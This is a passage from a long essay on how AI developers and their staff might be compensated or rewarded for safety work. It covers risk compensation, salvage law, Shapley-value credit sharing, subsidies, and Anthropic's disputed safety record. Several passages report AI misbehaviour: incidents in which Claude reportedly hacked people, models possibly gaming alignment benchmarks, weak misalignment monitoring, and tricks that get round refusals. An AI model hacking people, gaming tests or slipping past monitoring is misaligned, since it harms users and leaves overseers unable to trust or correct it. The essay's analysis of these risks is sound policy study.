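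If promising a safety measure makes it an obligation that no longer earns a reward, a company that hopes for a reward has a reason not to promise anything. A fund could avoid this by rewarding the promise itself, or by continuing to pay early signatories for a few years after they sign. Signing deserves less credit when every major rival signs on the same day, because no signatory then falls behind the others.

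Withdrawing a promise raises the opposite problem. If a company could cancel a promise and then take full credit for doing what it had promised, it would have an incentive to cancel. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, and on 30 November it paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei wrote that this was to let safety and security measures keep up with the pace of development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The old commitment applied only at particular levels of capability, so it might not have required this pause. Anthropic can fairly claim some credit for any sales it loses, but other people may have relied on the earlier promise, and the new pause doesn't make up for that.

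### Paying the people at risk

One response to the polluter objection is to reverse the payment, so that it goes to the people exposed to the risk. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) gives the example of a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. If developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable in general than people, could kill everyone, she bears her share of the risk. The paper argues that fairness therefore requires her to have a share of the benefits if it goes well.

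They generalise this into a Risk Compensation Principle, under which governments that aim at the public good should consider arranging compensation for people put at risk by someone else's activity, whether or not the harm happens. The principle matters most when full compensation afterwards would be impossible because the victims would be dead or the culprit couldn't afford to pay, both of which are likely in an AI catastrophe.

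The payments could be tiny for each person but large for a developer. Suppose a model exposes each of 8 billion people to an extra one-in-ten-million chance of death, and a government values each life at $1 million, less than many rich countries use. Each person should then get 10 cents, and the developer owes $800 million. If the developer halves the risk, it owes $400 million.

A charge like this gives the developer a reason to be careful without anyone rewarding it. Suppose the company in the invented case had to pay for all the harm it could expect to cause. Releasing on time would cost it $125 million in charges. The quick patch would cost it $55 million ($10 million in lost sales and $45 million in charges), and the full delay would cost it $35 million ($30 million in lost sales and $5 million in charges). It would choose the full delay out of self-interest. It would not wait the extra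 week, because it would lose $8 million in sales to save $5 million in charges.

Adding a reward for the same reduction in harm would make the incentive too strong. If a fund also paid the company a dollar for each dollar of harm prevented, removing the last $5 million of harm would be worth $10 million to the company, and it would wait the extra week even though the delay would be a net loss to society. To give a developer the right incentive, use of either the charge or the reward is enough for the same harm. The charge is fairer because the company pays for endangering people, whereas a reward from public funds could make those people pay the company.

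A developer can be responsible for the risk it creates and still deserve reward for reducing a risk it didn't create. Volvo introduced the modern three-point seat belt in 1959 and let other carmakers use the design. People still died in Volvos, and Volvo arguably owed its own customers a decent belt, but it didn't owe one to people who drove other cars. Similarly, a developer could pay for the risk that remains in its own model and receive a reward for publishing a safety method that rivals adopt. Bostrom and colleagues support something like this in a footnote, where they warn that charging innovators for the harm they do to outsiders, without also crediting them for the good they do, could produce worse incentives than doing neither.

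A developer that compensates people for a risk hasn't obtained their consent to it. The girl in Azerbaijan might refuse to accept a one-in-ten-million chance of death for 10 cents, and nobody has asked her. The principle makes imposing the risk less unfair, but someone can accept it and still think it is wrong to build superintelligence at all.

### The fortunes of early investors

Many of the people who own AI companies have already received far more than any safety fund is likely to pay. Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes that companies open to investors worldwide should develop artificial general intelligence under government rules. Governments would promise not to nationalise the companies or impose confiscatory taxes on them. Bostrom relies on shares mainly because property rights are older and better tested than any institution governments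 might invent for AI. Wide ownership would also give powerful people and rival countries a stake in keeping the arrangement.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his early work on digital currency, objected to Bostrom's proposal in a public exchange with him in 2025. Dai had turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic's first funding round, when the company was worth about $1 billion. He didn't want to add to the risk from AI or to signal that starting another AI company was a good idea. By the time of the exchange, Anthropic was planning to raise money at a valuation of $170 billion. Dai thought that founders and early investors had made the world more dangerous, and that Bostrom's proposal would legitimise giving them enormous wealth or influence in return.

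Bostrom asked why AI should be held to a different standard from the rest of the economy, where people's profits have little to do with whether they make human extinction more or less likely. He thought there was a presumption against taking money retroactively from people who had invested under the existing rules. If some of them had acted badly, he thought it might be more appropriate to adjust how much moral praise they get. He also allowed for higher taxes, such as an extra 10 percentage points on incomes above $1 trillion, so long as the total rate didn't approach 100%.

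The sums have grown since then. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion and raised more than $81 billion, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). At that valuation, a $100,000 stake bought when the company was valued at $1 billion would be worth $150 million, ignoring dilution from shares issued in between.

Bostrom's reply defends the investors' entitlement well. They bought their shares legally, and a government that seized those shares would struggle to get anyone to believe its later promises, including a promise to reward safety. But Dai's complaint was about desert and incentives, and an investor can be entitled to a fortune without deserving it. Less praise would also do little to deter someone who expects to make $150 million. A government that shares Dai's worry could announce higher taxes on future gains from risky development,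 which would change the incentive without breaking its promises.

Dai's own claim to compensation is less clear. He gave up a great deal for safety, but it is hard to tell whether he made anyone safer. Some participants in the discussion argued that one investor's refusal makes no difference when so many others want to invest. Others replied that early money is harder to replace, and that the support of people known for caring about safety had helped Anthropic recruit its first staff. Even if they are right, a fund for people who declined to invest would be impossible to run, because anyone could say afterwards that they had nearly bought shares, though Dai had mentioned his decision publicly by 2023, which is better evidence than most people could offer.

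Bostrom's two proposals also fit together poorly. Under the Risk Compensation Principle, the girl in Azerbaijan gets something because she is in danger, but under open investment she gets a dividend only if someone has bought shares for her. Bostrom concedes that people in poor countries would have very little influence, and suggests that charities or governments could buy shares on their behalf. He compares this with nationalisation by the United States, which would leave out nearly 96% of the world's population. Open investment does well on that comparison, but it doesn't compensate people for a risk they never chose if they must pay for their shares.

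### Anthropic's disputed record

The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The signatories accuse the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build such AI first. They also accuse it of weakening its safety pledges, lobbying for self-serving regulation, and using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. More than a thousand people signed within a week, including the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart and the moral philosophers Jeff McMahan, Peter Railton and R. Jay Wallace.

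Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, points out that some of the signatories are accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. The group therefore can't share a single baseline. An accelerationist may object only to the branding or the lobbying, while a safety researcher may object to the race itself.

Amodei had given his side a month earlier, in reply to criticism from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he listed nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially but made AI safer. Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June, and Amodei thought it had probably sacrificed much of a several-month lead. He also said that competitors sometimes cited the strictness of Anthropic's biological safeguards when selling against it. A lead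 of a few months had some value, since by October, according to Anthropic, a Chinese model nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws.

Most of the claims on each side could be true together, because the two sides judge Anthropic by different standards. Amodei compares the company with other frontier companies and with what it could have done itself, which makes a four-month delay a contribution. Critics who think nobody should race to build self-improving AI compare Anthropic with a company that stays out of the race. By that standard, the delay only made a dangerous business somewhat less dangerous. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) uses both standards. He greatly appreciates some of Anthropic's costly decisions, finds others deeply disappointing, and says a company can be the best available alternative and still not be good enough.

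Amodei's defence depends on a claim about how the industry would develop without Anthropic. He calls the strategy a "race to the top", in which a responsible company raises standards for the whole industry, and says it works only if the company is at the frontier. If he is right, building powerful models is part of how Anthropic makes AI safer. If not, Anthropic has added another strong competitor to a race, and its safeguards have to make up for that before it deserves any credit. Nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without Anthropic, which is a reason to be wary of rewarding the company on the strength of this argument.

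Even a company that is right to join the race may take on extra duties by doing so. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, So8res (2026) asks whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone if you think you can do it more safely than your competitors, and whether being paid billions changes the answer. So8res is Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and signed the statement. He has no confident answer, but he is sure that such a builder must do everything possible to change the circumstances that made the race seem necessary. On this view, Anthropic has a duty to campaign for regulation. Amodei's list includes the company's role in passing SB 53, a California safety law, but the Center for AI Safety says Anthropic lobbied to weaken safety bills.

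Anthropic may also have been paid already for its restraint. *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (Center for AI Safety, 2026) contrasts the company's safety branding with its conduct. If that branding accounts for 1% of the $1.5 trillion valuation, it was worth $15 billion to shareholders. Nobody knows the true share, and the gain would come from a reputation for safety, which can be mistaken. But any compensation for Anthropic's restraint should subtract what the company gained from being known for it.

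### Rescue at sea

Maritime law has long rewarded people who save ships, and its rules have also had to cover rescuers who helped cause the danger. Under the main treaty, the 1989 International Convention on Salvage, a salvor (someone who helps a ship or other property in danger) earns a reward if the help has a useful result. Lawyers call this "no cure, no pay". The ship's master or owner can refuse help, and a salvor who ignores a reasonable refusal gets nothing.

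A court or arbitrator sets the award to encourage salvage. They consider the value of what the salvor saved, the danger, the degree of success, the salvor's skill, effort, speed, expenses and risks, and any effort to protect the environment. Contribution, effort and sacrifice therefore all affect the amount, but the convention has no formula for combining them. The award can't exceed the value of the property saved, and the owners normally split it in proportion to the value of their saved property. If a ship worth $40 million and its cargo worth $10 million reach port, and the award is $5 million, the shipowner pays $4 million and the cargo owner pays $1 million.

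That rule gave salvors little reason to help a wrecked tanker that was worth almost nothing but could ruin a coastline. The convention therefore added special compensation. A salvor who works on a ship that threatens the environment can recover expenses from the shipowner even if the ship sinks. If the salvor also prevents or limits the damage, the tribunal can add up to 30% of the expenses, or in special cases up to 100%. Suppose a salvor spends $4 million on a tanker, prevents a spill, and earns an ordinary reward of $1 million. With a 30% increase, special compensation comes to $5.2 million, and the shipowner pays the $4.2 million difference between that and the ordinary reward.

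The salvage industry wasn't satisfied with reimbursement alone, which gave salvors too little incentive to keep tugs and crews ready between accidents. In 1997 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held in the *Nagasaki Spirit* case that the expenses salvors could claim covered their costs but no profit. Two years later the industry introduced an optional contract clause with agreed rates and a 25% bonus.

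People already bound to help usually can't claim salvage. The convention pays nothing for services under a contract made before the danger arose, unless they go beyond what the contract reasonably required. A crew normally can't claim for saving its own ship, but there are exceptions. In November 1940 a German warship set fire to the British tanker *San Demetrio*, and the crew abandoned her on the captain's orders. Some of them later found her still afloat, reboarded her and brought her home. An English court awarded them salvage because the order to abandon ship had ended their duty to save her.

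A tribunal can also reduce or refuse payment to the extent that the salvor's own fault or neglect made the rescue necessary or more difficult. Owning the ship in danger doesn't by itself prevent a claim, so a company can claim when one of its ships rescues another. The law reduces the award in proportion to the rescuer's responsibility for the danger, which is more flexible than a rule that anyone who created a risk deserves nothing.

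Under these rules, the company in the invented case would earn no reward, just as nobody owes a shipowner a reward for pumping out his own leaking tanker. The shipowner would, however, have to pay an outsider who did it for him. The testing group gets its usual fee under its contract. The evaluator's job was to find flaws, so she earns nothing extra for an ordinary report, but risking her savings went well beyond what her contract required. An outside researcher who found the flaw unasked would be closest to a salvor, as would a former employee who warned the public after resigning, like the crew who returned to the *San Demetrio*.

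Anthropic's strongest claim under this approach would be for Project Glasswing, because the flaws Mythos Preview found were in other companies' software. But Anthropic had helped make those flaws more dangerous by building a model so good at exploiting them, and a tribunal might reduce the award for that reason.

The comparison fails on how the reward is funded. A salvor's award comes out of the saved ship's market value and cannot exceed it. When a developer fixes a model, nobody is left with an asset worth $120 million. The convention also does little to reward saving lives, and the gravest risks from AI are to people. Those rescued owe their rescuers nothing, and a salvor who saves only people gets at most a fair share of what others earn for saving property or protecting the environment. Special compensation is a more useful precedent because the owner of the dangerous ship pays it and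 the amount starts from the salvor's expenses.

A court also can't inspect the accident that a delayed model would have caused, the way it can inspect a ship in harbour, and the people who know most about the flaw work for the company that wants the award. If the award rose with the danger, the company would profit from exaggerating it. But the more convincingly the company exaggerated, the more it would look at fault for having built the model.

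## Measuring the cost borne and the safety gained

A fund that wanted to pay AI developers or their staff for making AI safer would first have to estimate what the company or employee would otherwise have done. It would then estimate the loss in money and subtract any side benefits, such as a better reputation. Finally, it would estimate how much the contribution reduced the risk and divide the credit among everyone who helped.

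What the fund needs to measure depends on the purpose of the payment. It could compensate people for their losses without dividing the credit, or reward their contributions without measuring what they lost. To create an incentive, it mainly needs to estimate what would have happened otherwise.

### What would have happened otherwise

Choosing a baseline is a moral decision that data can't settle, but the fund may need data to apply the baseline it chooses. If the baseline is industry practice, the fund has to know which tests rivals run, and rivals keep some of them secret. Developers could keep the baseline low by saying little about precautions they all take.

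A company's obligations can differ from what it would actually have done. Suppose the company in the invented case delayed its model by six weeks, losing $5 million in sales each week, and says it would otherwise have launched on 1 March. Internal schedules, board minutes and advertising contracts could confirm this. A date in a press release proves little, because a company can announce a date it doesn't expect to meet. If the engineers' emails show that the product needed four more weeks anyway, the flaw caused only two weeks of delay, and the company gave up $10 million for safety instead of $30 million.

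A company that expects payment could therefore announce launch dates it can't meet. It could also actually behave worse. Some Russian chemical plants began producing more waste gases when they could earn carbon credits for destroying them.

The fund has to ask whether the evaluator would have kept her $1 million in equity if she had stayed silent. If she had already resigned, or her employer was about to dismiss her, she may have lost nothing by reporting. The employer holds most of the evidence and could write a damning performance review after she reports, so the fund should rely on records from before her report.

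### From lost sales to a net loss

The company lost $30 million in sales, but its overall loss is smaller. Suppose serving those customers would have used $12 million of computing power. Some customers waited for the launch, which brought back $5 million of profit, and the company's new reputation for care won it contracts worth another $6 million. The company is then $7 million worse off. The computing savings can be found in its accounts, and order histories would help estimate the profit from customers who waited. Estimating the gain from reputation requires asking new customers why they came, or comparing the company's share price with its rivals' on the day it announced the delay. The company has the best information on all three amounts, but it also has a reason to report the full $30 million as its loss.

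In defending Anthropic's record, Amodei acknowledged that people could suggest an ulterior motive for each of the costly decisions he listed. Mowshowitz doesn't believe any of them was a scheme, but he thinks other legitimate considerations, some not visible to the public, forced several of them. Where that happened, Anthropic had no better alternative, so it gave up less for safety than it seems.

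The evaluator's loss also depends on when the fund measures it. Her equity might be worth $1 million on the day she reports the flaw and $3 million a year later, or nothing if the company fails. The fund should use the same measurement date for every applicant, since applicants would otherwise choose the date when their equity was worth most. If her report leads to a better-paid job, the extra pay is also a side benefit.

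### Safety work that improves the product

Much safety work makes a product better. A model that follows instructions reliably is less likely to do harm and easier to sell. Jensen and colleagues represent this overlap with a number, θ (theta), in their formula for how safe a system is:

safety = A × (computing power spent on safety)^α × performance^(−θ)

Safety means the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster, and A and α describe how productive safety spending is. If θ is 0.5, a system with four times the performance is half as safe for the same safety spending. If θ is −0.5, the same improvement makes it twice as safe, so there is no safety tax. A company that wants compensation has a reason to say θ is high, and outsiders can't easily check that claim.

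A fund can avoid estimating θ by counting only the extra spending. Suppose a company spends $50 million on training that reduces harmful answers and improves useful ones, and would have spent $42 million for sales alone. Its absorbed cost is at most $8 million. If that $8 million also raised profit by $10 million, the company bore no cost.

Companies can inflate their reported safety costs by moving ordinary engineers into a department with "safety" in its name, or by counting reliability tests that customers demanded anyway. Critics call this safetywashing. A claim is more believable if the safety measure made the product worse in a way buyers notice, as when Fable 5's stricter safeguards lowered its score on computing tasks.

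A company can also exaggerate by choosing which of its actions to count. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei's list of costly acts includes supporting export controls, refusing to sell to companies based in China and giving 5% of Anthropic's stock to a public benefit fund. Amodei's critic Calvin had listed deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, the end of the commitment to pause, and a letter to Congress that blamed misconfiguration for incidents in which Claude had hacked people. Anthropic later walked back the letter. Amodei replied that the spending was ordinary business and that Anthropic could have handled some of the other matters better.

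A fund that pays for one delay can ignore most of both lists, but one that rewards a company's whole record has to subtract what the company did to raise the risk. It should also leave out generosity unrelated to safety. The gift of stock was expensive, but it makes AI safer only if somebody spends the money on safety work.

### How far the risk fell

In the invented case, the $125 million of expected harm from releasing the model on time could represent a 5% chance of $2.5 billion in damage. In that case, the delay cut the chance to 0.2%, leaving $5 million of expected harm. If the true chance without the delay was 2.5%, the delay prevented $57.5 million of expected harm instead of $120 million. Nobody could tell afterwards which estimate was right, because on either one the model would probably have done no damage even if the company had released it on time.

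Insurers can estimate the probability of an accident from records when there have been enough similar ones, as with car accidents. Nobody has records of AI catastrophes, so developers base their arguments about risk on tests, experience with earlier models and judgment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains one of the most detailed of these arguments. Anthropic uses eight main claims to argue that misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, poses a low risk of catastrophe.

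Anthropic states these risk estimates in words rather than numbers. It calls it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment it doesn't know about, and "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if they did. If "very unlikely" means 1% to 10% and "somewhat likely" means 55% to 75%, the chance that a model is misaligned and the safeguards fail is between 0.25% and 4.5%. That is an eighteenfold range, and a reward proportional to the risk would vary just as much.

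METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, examined the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Its best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. This matters for a reward because if a model is safe because it can't yet cause a catastrophe, the developer's safety work has prevented little harm so far, even though its overall claim is true.

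The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. They had read the internal version, which included examples that Anthropic left out of the public one. Those examples made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A fund that read only the public version would therefore have overestimated the monitoring.

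Even these reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have redacted their review or vetoed its publication. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers didn't change any of their conclusions. But the veto matters even if it isn't used, because the public sees only the reviews that a company allows to be published. METR expected different terms for its later work.

An earlier case shows that a company can be right about its risk even when the evidence it presents is inadequate. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic's evidence included a small staff survey in which it had counted one missing answer as a no. METR agreed with the conclusion, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It relied on other evidence, including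 its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research.

By August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its own research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just under 2 and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic's public wording was accurate but could still have given readers the wrong impression.

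METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. This may well be true, and it could even make the redactions a safety measure, but the company could give the same reason for withholding evidence that embarrassed it. METR partly remedied this by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

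Evaluators also depend on developers for their data. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, it worked mainly from information supplied by Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR had ten business days of access to run a few tests of its own, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved it. METR was not paid for the work, so it had one less reason to please Anthropic, but it still needed to stay on good terms with the company.

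Sometimes the developer doesn't know how safe its product is either. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report of that name, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers and raised its past estimate of one chemical and biological risk as a result. Even though nobody had lied, a fund that paid for classifiers by the month would have paid for some protection that wasn't there.

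In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving a personal view, argues that it is too early to talk of verifying companies' claims about losing control of AI, because the claims are too imprecise to prove or disprove. When a model does well on an alignment benchmark, she adds, it is hard to tell whether training has just taught it to game the test. She wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Other scientists could then judge the investigators' work, which would make it harder for a company to hire a friendly investigator. Her proposal would help a compensation fund, but it conflicts with the secrecy that led to Anthropic's redactions.

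### Safety scorecards

Scorecards are a cheaper measure. Seven experts graded nine companies for the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. Krishan's *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (2026) reports that Anthropic led in five of the six areas, but that the panel criticised it for "questionable military engagements". An overall grade hides mixed results like this. AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) reports that the industry as a whole failed to deal with "existential" threats, so a prize for first place would have rewarded the best performer in a group that was failing overall.

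Other scorecards test the models themselves. The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) measures how well a model refuses harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, so a model that refuses everything can't score highly. It also tests whether common tricks can get round the refusals. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a tracker of how models behave when they act on their own. Leading models differed widely, and models that anyone can download did worst.

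These tests can show that one model is safer than another, but not what the safety cost or who produced it. A developer might get a high score by copying a method that a rival spent years developing. Scores also don't measure how much harm was prevented. Refusing 95% of dangerous requests instead of 90% could prevent a great deal of harm or hardly any, depending on what the additional requests were. And if a fund pays by score, developers will train their models to score well on the test.

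### Dividing the credit

Suppose the fund accepts that the delay in the invented case prevented $120 million of harm. Preventing that harm required both the company's delay and a report from either the evaluator or the testing group.

Hurka's test, which is based on what would have happened without each participant, assigns the full $120 million to the company and nothing to the two finders, because removing either report alone changes nothing. But if neither had reported the flaw, the company would have released the model on time, so the finders get nothing only because there were two of them.

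The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a method in 1953 that avoids this. Imagine that the participants join one at a time, and credit each with the amount by which the total rises when they arrive. Then average the results over every possible order. With three participants there are six orders:

| Order of joining | Company adds | Evaluator adds | Testing group adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company, evaluator, group | $0 | $120 million | $0 |
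| Company, group, evaluator | $0 | $0 | $120 million |
| Evaluator, company, group | $120 million | $0 | $0 |
| Evaluator, group, company | $120 million | $0 | $0 |
| Group, company, evaluator | $120 million | $0 | $0 |
| Group, evaluator, company | $120 million | $0 | $0 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **$80 million** | **$20 million** | **$20 million** |

In symbols, the Shapley value of participant *i* is:

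φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here *n* is the number of participants, *S* is any group of them that leaves out *i*, |S| is its size, and *v(S)* is what the group could achieve by itself. The sum (Σ) covers every such group, including the empty one. The second bracket is what *i* adds to the group. The first is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of *S* arrive before *i*. An exclamation mark means multiplying a whole number by every smaller one down to 1, so 3! = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, and 0! counts as 1. The evaluator adds something only if it arrives after the company and before the testing group. That happens in 1! × 1! ÷ 3! = 1/6 of the orders, so the formula gives the evaluator a sixth of $120 million, or $20 million.

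Shapley proved that no other method meets all four of these conditions. The shares add up to the total, people who add the same amount to every group get equal shares, and anyone who adds nothing to any group gets nothing. If the participants work together on two separate projects, each participant's share of the combined total is the sum of their shares from the two projects.

The shares look very different from the losses, taken here before any deductions:

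| | Shapley value | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Company | $80 million | $30 million |
| Evaluator | $20 million | $1 million |
| Testing group | $20 million | $0 |

A fund with $6 million for rewards would give the company $4 million and the evaluator and testing group $1 million each. The evaluator would happen to get back exactly what she lost, the company would get less than a seventh of its loss, and the testing group would be $1 million better off. Full compensation would cost $31 million, nearly all of it for the company.

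The calculation requires an estimate of what every possible combination of contributors would have achieved, including combinations that never worked separately. Suppose the testing group would have had a 50% chance of finding the flaw without the evaluator, while she was certain to find it. The shares become $70 million for the company, $40 million for the evaluator and $10 million for the group. She therefore has a reason to argue that the group might have missed the flaw, and the group has a reason to deny it.

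A company can also increase its share by hiring more testers. If a third finder reports the same flaw, the company's share rises to $90 million and each finder's falls to $10 million. With nine finders, the company gets $108 million and each finder gets about $1.3 million. The company's share grows even though the extra testers haven't made anyone safer, because they make each other replaceable while the company remains indispensable.

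Researchers have found a related problem in paying for training data. *Attribution-Based Compensation Is Incentive-Incompatible for LLMs* (2026) considers schemes that would pay authors according to how much their writing influences a model's output. The researchers tested this on NanoGPT, a small language model, using TRAK, a method for tracing a model's output back to its training data. By shifting the measured influence towards copyright-free text, they cut every author's pay by 62.5% without having to deceive anyone or alter the authors' work. The model could still write in the authors' styles, though it became somewhat less accurate. A developer that controls the records of a safety project could likewise shift credit from outside testers to its own staff.

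According to RadicalxChange, AI companies also object that methods such as Shapley values would cost more to run on training data than the data is worth. The number of groups to evaluate doubles with each extra participant, so three participants form 8 groups, counting the empty one, and twenty form more than a million. This is a serious obstacle with millions of documents but a minor one for a safety fund, since few delays involve more than a handful of people and organisations.

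### How much of its income a company deserves

The philosopher Thomas Mulligan applies the same method to the income of AI companies in his paper *What Do AI Companies Deserve?*, which he summarises in *AI distribution and Shapley value* (Mulligan, 2026). The paper separates what developers add to their models, such as fine-tuning (further training that adapts a model to its use), from what others or the public add, such as public training data and some of the algorithms. If people and firms deserve income only for what they contribute, the companies don't deserve the part that comes from these outside contributions. Mulligan finds that the part they do deserve is "plausibly small".

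A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model earns $300 million in profit and would be worthless without any one of public data, published algorithms and the company's fine-tuning. Each then has a Shapley value of $100 million, so the company deserves a third of the profit. But if the public data came from two sources and the model needed both, the company's share would drop to $75 million for the same work. Mulligan considers his general conclusion robust, but any exact figure depends on how one counts the contributors.

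Mulligan proposes taxing AI systems according to their ability. Governments would ideally tax people this way too, but they can't observe people's ability, so they tax earnings, and some people respond by working less. Mulligan argues that governments can observe an AI system's ability. A tax based on ability doesn't rise when the system runs for more hours, so it gives the owner no reason to cut back. In his model, the tax brings the more able and profitable systems down to a common level of profit.

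His argument weakens a company's claim to compensation for a delay. If the company in the invented case deserved only a third of its income, it deserved only $10 million of the $30 million it gave up. The company may still be entitled to the other $20 million under existing law, but a fund that pays people what they deserve needn't replace that money. The company might also deserve less credit for safety, since developers' safety methods draw on published research too. The argument doesn't weaken the evaluator's claim to her savings.

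The tax could also reduce how much safety costs developers. Suppose it leaves a developer with $100 million of the profit from each highly profitable system. If safeguards lower a model's ability and cut its pre-tax profit from $300 million to $250 million, the tax falls from $200 million to $150 million. The developer still keeps $100 million, so it has no loss to be compensated for. This works only if the tests measure ability accurately, but a developer would save money if its model did badly on them. Anthropic says one limitation of its risk assessment is that its models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believes.

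### What the Shapley value leaves out

The evaluator and the testing group each get $20 million, although she lost most of her savings and the group lost nothing. Their shares would still be equal if she had reported the flaw only to embarrass a manager. The formula leaves out sacrifice and motive, which is fine for a measure of contribution, but anyone who thinks people deserve rewards for courage or concern has to assess those separately.

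Responsibility for the risk is harder to ignore. The company gets $80 million of credit for delaying a model that it made dangerous, because the calculation starts when the flawed model already exists and treats the company as free to release it. If the company was obliged to act on any warning, it adds nothing by doing so, and the evaluator and testing group get $60 million each.

The calculation can also start before the company builds the model. Without the company, there is no harm. With it, there is $125 million of harm if nobody finds the flaw and $5 million if someone does. The evaluator and testing group still get $20 million each, but the company's share is now −$45 million. These figures count only harm. If the model also did $60 million of good for people who never paid for it, whether or not anyone found the flaw, the company's share would be $15 million.

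## Paying companies: subsidies, prizes and shared profits

In the invented case, the full delay costs the company $20 million more than the quick patch and prevents another $40 million of harm. If no law requires the longer delay, a government could offer the company $30 million to choose it, and both the company and the public would be better off. The offer would work as an incentive even if the company didn't deserve compensation.

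A government that doesn't want to negotiate over every delay can base payments on something easier to observe, such as spending, a test result or a contract.

### Subsidies and tax credits

A government can pay part of the cost of safety work through a subsidy, or take that part off the company's tax bill through a tax credit. The company qualifies for either by spending money on the work, so nobody has to estimate how much harm the work prevented.

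Suppose a tax credit covers 20% of safety spending. A company that spends $50 million gets $10 million. If it would have spent $45 million without the credit, the government has paid $10 million for $5 million of extra work. Paying only for spending above an expected level, as the main American tax credit for research does, would reduce the cost to $1 million. But a company that has always spent heavily on safety has a high expected level, so it gets less than a company that neglected safety and has just begun to catch up.

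A tax credit does little for a company that makes a loss unless the government pays it out in cash. It also doesn't cover lost sales or other forgone advantages, because they aren't spending.

Cheaper safety work can also encourage developers to go faster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three equal labs moving from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the main scenario, they race through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Both figures are assumptions from a forecasting group's worked example. Making safety research 25% more productive in the model lowers the risk only to 66%, because the labs speed up. It would have fallen to 63% if they had kept their pace.

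### Which developer to subsidise

Jensen and colleagues used their racing model to study what happens when an outsider, such as a government, lowers the price of computing power. A developer can use the discount for safety or for performance, which depends on computing power like this:

performance = B × (computing power spent on performance)^β

B and β describe how productive that spending is, as A and α do for safety. If identical developers all get the discount, a disaster becomes less likely only when θ, the number that links performance to danger, is below α/β. If α and β are both 0.5, for example, that threshold is 1. If every developer then doubles its computing power for both purposes, each one's odds of avoiding a disaster rise by about 19% when θ is 0.5 and fall by about 16% when θ is 1.5.

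A large enough discount for a single developer can make everyone safe, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can be careful without falling behind. This assumes that a better system doesn't win a bigger prize, and the discount gives one company a near-monopoly. Smaller discounts can make a disaster more likely, and their effect depends heavily on who gets them.

In the model, the intuitive policy of helping the developer that worries most about safety is right when that developer thinks safety is far harder to achieve than its rival does, and only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. When their beliefs differ only somewhat, helping the more cautious one often makes things worse.

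Developers can also differ in how bad they think a disaster would be. In the model, it is often better to subsidise the less worried one. If the worried developer gets the money, its rival falls behind and cuts corners to catch up, and the worried developer may not be able to make up for that. A less worried developer that gets the subsidy can use its lead to spend more on safety, while the worried one won't sacrifice much safety to keep up. With some settings, though, subsidising the worried developer works better, and the three researchers tested particular values instead of proving a general rule.

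*Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, Jensen's summary of later work with Trager and Emery-Xu, finds that three policies did better than a discount with no conditions. A government could subsidise only safety research, subsidise all the spending of any developer that an auditor certifies as safe enough, or penalise developers that fail the audit. The two policies that use an audit could do much better than subsidies for safety research, in both cost and results. The auditor judges how safe a developer will be once it has the subsidy, so the government doesn't have to guess which company has the right attitude. Developers might even welcome heavy penalties, because each could then be careful without worrying that the others will cut corners.

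### When customers pay for safer models

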